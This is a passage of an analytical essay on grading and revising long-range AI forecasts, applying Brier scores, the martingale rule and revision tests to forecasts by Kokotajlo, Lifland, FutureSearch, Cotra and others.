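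A likelihood ratio can also express this uncertainty. If the surprising scores were 1.5 times as probable in futures where AGI arrives by 2039 as in those where it arrives later, the 2050 median should move to about 2047. If they were three times as probable, it should move to 2039. Even AGI in 2027 would not strictly refute the original median, because the experts gave some chance to early dates.

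Over nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8.

### When a slow forecast gets a good score

A distant deadline can make it hard to see how slow a forecast was. In the panel's first year, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

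If the proof holds, the event happened 14 years before the deadline, and the experts' Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. That is a good score, even though probably few of them expected a solution in 2026. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86. His score is much worse partly because he named an earlier deadline. A grader needs probabilities for nearby dates as well as the end date to tell whether a forecast of slow change was too slow.

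### A sceptic's list for the end of 2027

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, made a sceptical forecast that people can check much sooner. Lunt, a programmer, wrote it in response to *AI 2027* and predicted, among other things, that by the end of 2027:

- AI will not be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most AI researchers and coders.
- AI will not have substantially sped up software projects.
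- People will broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau.
- AI will not produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident.
- AI will not drive well enough for someone who buys a car never to have to drive it.
- AI will beat a wide variety of video games that it has not played before.

Lunt's main reason is a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step logic, which language models do well. Deep thinking makes new and useful connections, and Lunt believes language models are bad at it because of their design. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers, then has to commit to each word before going on, so it can't easily explore many ideas and abandon the poor ones.

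Most of these are predictions that something will not happen by a deadline, so they cannot be confirmed before then, but some already look doubtful. Todd finds that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, which seems to conflict with the prediction that AI will not "meaningfully" improve itself, although a defender of Lunt could dispute what "meaningfully" means.

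The mathematical results threaten Lunt's reasoning more than they threaten any single item in the forecast. Lunt said models succeeded at olympiad problems because they had seen millions of similar ones, but that explanation is weaker for problems no human had solved. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of significant open problems by October 2026. If the proofs are correct, either language models can do something like deep thinking or important mathematics needs less of it than Lunt thought.

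Other predictions may well come true. AI has not fully automated AI research, and Lunt could still be right that it won't by the end of 2027. The wording of the prediction about cars is a problem because, as a commenter noted, Waymo already operates driverless cars but doesn't sell them. People may therefore be unable to buy one for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Lunt admits relying on intuition and gives no probabilities, so a grader can count hits and misses but can't calculate a Brier score.

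### Does a good short-term record earn trust?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast answers to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity up to 2100. In September 2025, the institute published a follow-up on the questions whose deadlines had passed.

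Superforecasters and experts in the field both badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Both groups' forecasts were also too low on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

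Across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much long-term danger they had forecast. A reader therefore couldn't use the short-term results to decide whom to believe about 2100.

A later survey asked people who mostly expected fast progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions for the year from 421 forecasters, whom it recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Epoch AI analysed the results, which include these:

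| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

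The forecasters did well on most of the tests but worse on AI's effects in the world. Part of the revenue error came from starting with an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. But even if they had tripled the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with between 70% and 87% for the other questions in the table. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found more obvious overconfidence in his own survey. He asked readers for ranges with a 90% chance of being right, but on one question their ranges overlapped so little that at most half could contain the answer.

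People in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted AI test results slightly better than those who expected them sooner. Their average scores were 0.059 and −0.014, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about slow forecasts in general, because about 80% of the later group still expected such machines by 2040.

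Test scores may also be the wrong thing to compare. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. Two such people could predict every score correctly and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

Todd's comparison, published on 24 October 2026, covers 18 months of progress and more kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted that something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

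Todd's assessment seems to conflict with the AI Forecast Ledger, which found just one hit among five famous predictions, but the two use different standards. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Todd's approach is more useful for judging the speed of progress. But a leader whose predictions come true up to a year late is less reliable than "slightly too optimistic" suggests to someone who has to act by a certain date.

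Todd's choice of questions also matters, because most concern tests, revenue and mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly. On GDP and employment, the forecasters who expected little change were right. Todd is also assessing his own forecasts along with other people's, though he is open about his errors. In three of the five formal forecasts he discusses, the result fell within his range. In the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

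### One striking success among many forecasters

People who trust Kokotajlo's predictions about later dates usually cite his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about technology "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects were wrong even in their general direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. His record therefore supports the dates of AI milestones in *AI 2027* more than its political predictions.

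It is also a single success, which people noticed because it succeeded, and readers forget the forecasts that fail. Suppose 200 people write detailed forecasts, and each forecast has a 2% chance of matching events closely by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 98%, and on average four will.

The success is still evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster in 20 is truly skilled and has a 40% chance of producing a forecast this successful, while the others have a 2% chance. Of 2,000 forecasters, 40 skilled and 38 lucky ones would succeed, so a success raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 5% to about 51%. The calculation depends on how many people tried and how many of them were skilled, and nobody knows either number.

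A second forecast from the same person is a cleaner test of whether the first was lucky, because readers know whom to watch before the results come in. Todd ranks the second forecast, *AI 2027*, among the most accurate so far. It was too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This record makes luck a less likely explanation for the 2021 forecast's accuracy, but the hardest test of *AI 2027*, its prediction of a rapid takeoff in 2027, is still to come.

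### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts. He found that their accuracy fell close to chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues gave long-range forecasters a better chance of being right by choosing things that change slowly. They graded experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage.

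That gives some support to trusting people with good short-term records, at least on slow-moving subjects, but AI is not slow-moving. If there is a 10% chance each year of a change that makes a forecast's assumptions useless, there is a 59% chance that they remain usable after five years but only a 7% chance after 25. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that none of the expert forecasts of AGI seem especially reliable, although every group it reviewed had moved its dates earlier in recent years.

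Eighteen months of results are therefore much better evidence about whose forecasts to trust for 2027 than for 2050. But most of those results are test scores and revenue figures, and no one's forecast of when AI will replace the researchers who build it has been tested yet.

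## How should a long-range forecast be revised?

Long-range forecasters change their predicted dates long before anyone can check them. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed theirs back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. These revisions could mean that they were learning from events or that their estimates were never reliable. Probability theory helps distinguish the two because it limits how a rational forecaster's estimates can move.

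### Why the next revision should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance and is waiting for a report about it. There is a 40% chance that the report will be encouraging, which would raise the estimate to 60%. A discouraging report must then lower it to 10%, because the possible new estimates have to average out to the current one:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

If a discouraging report would lower the estimate only to 20%, the average would be 36%, and the forecaster should say 36% now, without waiting for the report. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. If *p*ₜ is the probability at time *t*, the rule is

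E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at time *t*] = *p*ₜ,

where E means the average over everything the forecaster thinks might happen.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. In the example, the estimate has a 60% chance of falling, but a rise would be larger. The forecaster can therefore say that their confidence will probably be a little lower next month, but not that they expect it to be lower on average.

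Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he had private information that favoured earlier dates. He left his median unchanged for the time being, but planned to return to the question in one to three months and expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier then.

If he expected his forecast to move earlier on average, he should have moved it at once. But he may have meant only that it was more likely to move earlier than later, or he may not have worked out how much the information should change it. His median for the Automated Coder did move about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. The reasons he gave then were public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change he could have made in December.

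The rule also means that only surprises justify a revision. One minor reason the AI Futures Project gave for its April change was that some company researchers still predicted automated AI research soon. The team argued that these predictions are some evidence, because it would be a good reason for doubt if nobody at the companies expected automation by 2029. The predictions do support an early date, but the team already knew what these researchers believed, so they justify moving to an earlier date only if the team had expected some of the researchers to change their minds.

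### Why a median can slip when nothing has happened

The martingale rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2029". Forecasters more often publish a median date, which can move in a predictable direction.

Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each year from 2025 to 2034. The chances add up to 50% by the end of 2029, so the median is the start of 2030. If two years pass without the event, each of the eight remaining years now has a 12.5% chance, and the median moves to the start of 2031. The median is a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

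The probabilities in this example still follow the rule. At first, the chance of the event by the end of 2029 is 50%. After two years, there is a 20% chance that it has happened, in which case the probability is 100%. Otherwise, three of the eight remaining years fall before the deadline, so the probability is 37.5%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%.

In general, if a forecaster gave a chance of *q* to the period that has now passed, the new median is the date by which they previously gave a chance of (1 + *q*)/2. In the example *q* is 0.2, so the new median is the old 60% date.

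How fast the median date drifts depends on the shape of the forecast. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't already happened, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the median date moves back a full year for each year that passes without the event. A technology can therefore stay "a few years off" for decades without anyone reasoning badly.

Conversely, a median that stays the same over the years implies that progress was faster than expected. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028 ever since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. Each year without it should have pushed his median later, so by keeping the date he implied that AI had progressed faster than he first expected, unless he never recalculated.

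Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in about nine months during 2025, and drift explains little of the change. Even if he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in those months, drift would have moved his median only to the date by which he had previously thought AGI 55% likely. That date was probably only months after his old median, so most of the two-and-a-half-year shift was a real change of mind.

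### Two tests for a series of revisions

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test in 1987 that looks for patterns in successive forecasts of the same event. If *r*ₜ is one revision and *r*ₜ₋₁ is the one before it, the tester fits

*r*ₜ = *b* × *r*ₜ₋₁ + noise.

For a forecaster who uses all available information, *b* should be zero. If *b* is positive, each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, so the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Someone who goes from 30% to 35%, 40% and 45% in three months probably had good reason to say 45% earlier. A negative *b* means the forecaster tends to overshoot and then turn back. Nordhaus found mostly slow reactions in the economic and energy forecasts he studied.

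The AI Futures Project has published a history of its authors' median forecasts for AGI, which allows a rough version of this test. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and 2027, then back to 2028, the end of 2029, about 2030 and December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, then back to 2033 and 2035. After the first revision, six of Kokotajlo's seven revisions went in the same direction as the one before, as did five of Lifland's six. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least this many would repeat the previous direction about 6% of the time for Kokotajlo and 11% for Lifland.

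This suggests that both men reacted slowly, but the evidence is weak. The project reconstructed some of the early figures. For example, it inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 from a 30% chance he had given to 2040. The gaps between revisions range from weeks to years, and medians can drift later by themselves. The two men also work together and respond to the same news. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes a field-wide swing in 2025, when many people expected AGI sooner after the first reasoning models and then moved their dates later than they had been before.

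Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, also economists, published a test in 2021 that uses the size of the revisions. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% or 100%.

A rational forecaster's movement, measured by the squared change in probability, should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind should therefore be getting closer to an answer. If *p* is the current probability and *p*′ is the next one, then E[*p*′] = *p* by the martingale rule, so the expected squared change is E[*p*′²] − *p*². Uncertainty is *p* − *p*², so its expected fall is (*p* − *p*²) − (E[*p*′] − E[*p*′²]), which also equals E[*p*′²] − *p*².

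Here is an invented forecaster who gives a milestone 30%, then 10%, 20% and 60%:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Movement adds up to 0.21, but uncertainty rose by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24. The forecaster has changed their mind a lot and is less sure than at the start, which looks like overreaction.

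A single path like this proves little, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster starts at 50% and consults two independent experts, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If the first expects the event, the forecaster moves to 80%. If the second agrees, the forecaster moves to 94%. If the second disagrees, which happens 32% of the time, the forecaster goes back to 50%. Movement then totals 0.18 and uncertainty hasn't fallen, although the forecaster did nothing wrong. When the experts agree, movement is only 0.11 and uncertainty falls by 0.19. Weighted by how often each case occurs, both quantities average 0.13.

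A tester therefore needs many questions, and Augenblick and Rabin used large collections of forecasts by people, algorithms and markets. The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event, but the AI Futures Project mostly charts medians. A commenter on its April post asked for a graph of how the project's full probability distributions had changed, or just a list of the values. With those figures, outsiders could start to run the test.

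### What Kokotajlo and Lifland changed

The table lists the two authors' main revisions since they published *AI 2027*. AGI here means AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost any cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| AGI | July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the old model; METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
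| AGI | August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's analysis |
| AGI | November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted by judgement |
| AGI | April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Same as for the Automated Coder |
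| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; more useful coding agents |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Starting point |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Each column combines forecasts of different milestones, so it can't be read as one series. Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI and his 2027 date is for an AI that has to be superhuman only at AI research, so the second is not a revision of the first. Lifland and colleagues gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% for AGI before 2028, so at least one of them again had a median no later than 2027.

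FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) treats two different milestones as one in this way. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines forecast, compares the authors' 2025 dates for a superhuman coder with their 2026 dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project considers a somewhat easier milestone. The change of milestone may therefore explain some of what FutureSearch describes as the authors having "snapped back" to earlier dates.

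### New evidence or new assumptions?

The team's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier forecast. Most of the change came from different modelling rather than from disappointing AI progress.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model's accelerating version gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years as follows:

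| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the team had predicted. Even that figure excludes a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5, because it uses horizons at an 80% success rate and the result was at 50%.

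The largest item corrects two mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, the easy improvements come first. If the second improvement takes twice as much work as the first, the third takes three times as much, and so on, a company that does twice as much research makes only about 1.4 times as many improvements. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. About half of that error came from the coding mistake the team found while answering titotal, and the rest came from an optimistic way of filling in the intermediate years.

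Forecasters should correct their mistakes, but the martingale rule helps less with these corrections. It is meant for forecasters who have already thought of every possibility and worked out what each implies, and someone who finds a bug has not done so. They can, however, allow in advance for errors they haven't found.

In April 2025, Lifland put the superhuman coder later than his models did, and he was later glad he had. In December he set his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, rather than the new model's late 2030, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. He made a smaller adjustment in the same direction in August 2026, but in November METR reported much faster progress than the model had predicted.

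Two or three errors in one direction are a poor guide to the direction of the next. A forecaster who knows which way a model is wrong can usually correct it, but if the direction is unknown, it makes more sense to widen the forecast at both ends. In December, Kokotajlo did this by keeping his median and raising his probabilities of dramatic change by the end of 2026 to 9% and of no AGI even by 2050 to 6%.

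### Were the reversals an overreaction?

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their predicted AGI dates back by years in 2025, then began to reverse the change within four months. Distant dates are very sensitive to small changes in the rate of growth, as thezvi also notes about forecasting exponentials, so such large swings are not necessarily erratic.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If ten doublings remain, that change alone makes the forecast date 15 months earlier. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Neither change is extreme, but together they make the date almost two years earlier in this simple calculation.

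Kokotajlo had also announced in advance how he would respond. He wrote in December that he thought AI's rapid benchmark gains would probably slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly, and that he would move to earlier dates if the gains continued. The gains continued, and he moved his dates earlier.

Kokotajlo may have overreacted to thin evidence. The AI Futures Project had added results from only three new AI models and switched to METR's revised test, which gave a shorter doubling time for the same AI models. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's test result had already helped to shorten his doubling time, so he may have counted some of the evidence of its ability twice.

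FutureSearch moved its forecast much less, from 2032 in April 2025 to 2031 a year later. Its forecaster had noticed that events resembled the scenario. For example, Anthropic's Mythos had become a capable hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to it. The Pentagon had also threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic. The hacking is some evidence about AI's abilities, but a political dispute is little help in predicting when AI will outperform the best programmers. FutureSearch more reasonably used the dispute to raise its estimate of the chance of the scenario's later political events.

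A small revision isn't necessarily a better one. If companies have superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027, FutureSearch will have reacted too little.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's record shows signs of both overshooting and reacting too slowly. They moved their forecast to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026, which looks like overshooting. But all three revisions in 2026 were in the same direction, a pattern Nordhaus associated with reacting too slowly. The revisions were large in April, slight in August and large again in November. This also fits thezvi's complaint that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

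Both may be true, because the two sets of revisions had different causes. In 2025 the authors revised their forecasts mostly in response to their own models. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he still intuitively expected the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late, but that this intuition was probably wrong and he was mostly going with the model. If the milestones arrive in 2027, he will have deferred to the model too much. His decision would still not have been foolish when he made it, since he had just spent months improving the model and knew of no better method.

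Some changes in a forecast are noise. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April post, one person gave a median of early 2031 for fully automated AI research and compared their views with those in the post. They later wrote that the comparison wasn't accurate, mostly because they had thought more carefully, and that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". A forecaster whose views shift like this can average several estimates made on different days before publishing a change.

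When many forecasters revise their forecasts together, a reader should check whether they had separate reasons. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world, and calls METR's report the most influential new evidence behind their recent alarm. If ten of them changed their dates because of that report, a reader who has already taken it into account should not revise a forecast again because ten people agree.

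### How one wrong input dated a forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a long report that forecast AI from biological anchors, or comparisons with the human brain. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a brain, and when someone could afford it. She counted better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power. Her median forecast for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

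In a 2026 blog post, Scott Alexander wrote that much of the structure of Cotra's report had held up, but that 2050 now seemed far too late. He traced the error mainly to one input, the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that for language models this requirement had been halving about every eight months.

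As a simplified example, suppose that in 2020 AI is 20 doublings of effective compute away from the goal, and that the computing power companies can afford doubles every two years.

| Algorithms double effective compute every | Doublings per year, including computing power | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 22 | 2042 |
| 8 months | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 10 | 2030 |

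The distance to the goal and the method are the same in both rows, but one number moves the date by 12 years.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a later model of the same family, kept the comparison with the brain and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With his original settings, it gave 2040 as the date for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on computing power and algorithms similarly bring its median forward, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

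These results show that a forecast can be very inaccurate even if its method has some value, but not that the method is correct. Nobody knows yet how much computing power AGI needs, so the comparison with the brain could also be badly wrong. Anyone who re-runs an old model in 2026 knows which dates now sound reasonable, and may stop looking for errors once the model produces such a date.

### When to change an input and when to replace the model

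Changing an input is the better choice if researchers can measure that input separately and the new value removes the error without causing others. The speed of algorithmic progress meets the first condition because researchers can estimate it from past AI models without knowing when AGI will arrive.

Forecasters can also make such corrections easier by saying exactly what they got wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the forecaster had expected time horizons to be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. The actual ratio seemed to be about 20. Readers can replace the 4 with 20 and see which other conclusions change.

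A model needs replacing if no plausible inputs make it fit the evidence, if it leaves out something important, or if its main measure no longer indicates when the milestone will arrive. The AI Futures Project kept the idea of effective compute from the biological anchors approach, but stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need. It thought AI's performance on tests had become better evidence.

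In August 2026 the team changed its main measure again, from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. The date is very sensitive to the doubling time. If coding uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months, as corrected surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date becomes November 2027.

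Kokotajlo became more confident because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team conceded that its members might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had set the inputs for each method without seeing the other results.

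Replacing a model also has a drawback, because the new one has no record of predictions. A forecaster who replaces the model after every miss can never accumulate a bad record. To prevent this, the forecaster can run the old and new models side by side for a while and publish both results. The December post compared the two models' dates, so readers can see how little new evidence was behind the five-year delay.

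Lifland and colleagues have not settled what kind of revision November's surprise requires. They could test their candidate explanations by checking what else each one predicts. If AI's research taste was better than they had assumed, for instance, direct tests of research taste should show it. If a new training method caused the acceleration, progress should slow once companies have used up its benefits. Until they know which explanation is right, their 2027 dates are best treated as provisional.

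### How to keep a record that others can check

The most useful habit is to keep an unedited copy of every forecast. The AI Futures Project does this for some of its forecasts. Its November post links to a dated copy of Kokotajlo's August forecast, so anyone can compare the two. But the team has edited older material, including the supplementary documents it changed in August when it decided to assume no slowdown. Readers need both the original and the edited versions to grade the earlier forecasts fairly.

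A dated log can then record the reason for each change. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project switched the default settings on its website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's because journalists had confused the two. Anyone who visited before and after would have seen the dates move, although neither man had changed his mind. A good entry includes the milestone, the old and new figures, and how much of the change came from the passing of time, new data, a corrected mistake, a new model or a new definition.

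Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would move to earlier dates if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and to later ones if it only doubled or grew less. By July, the leading companies' revenue had more than tripled. He also wanted to rethink the model around coding uplift once he had a reliable trend. The team made that change in August, though its trend still rested largely on surveys and guesses. When a reader of the April post asked what would prompt future revisions, the AI Futures Project included evidence that time horizons were clearly growing faster than exponentially.

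These triggers give a direction but not a size. Adding sizes lets the forecaster check them against the martingale rule. Suppose someone gives the Automated Coder a 30% chance by some date and plans these revisions:

| Revenue growth | Chance | First plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Moderate | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Slow | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| Average | | 35% | 30% |

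The first plan averages 35%, so either the planned revisions are too high or the current forecast should already be 35%. The corrected plan averages 30%, which matches the current forecast.

A fixed schedule helps too, because forecasters who publish only after dramatic news will mostly record dramatic changes. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, though the next one slipped to August. The November post came out five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Forecasters who publish in a hurry can label their figures preliminary and set a date for confirming them.

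Finally, a forecast should show a model's output separately from the forecaster's overall judgement. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* did this in April 2025, giving results from two models and then an "all-things-considered" forecast. In Lifland's January 2026 figures, his own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes or underestimate shortages of training data. But his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy. If he had published only his own dates, readers could not tell whether a future revision came from the model or from either of these adjustments.
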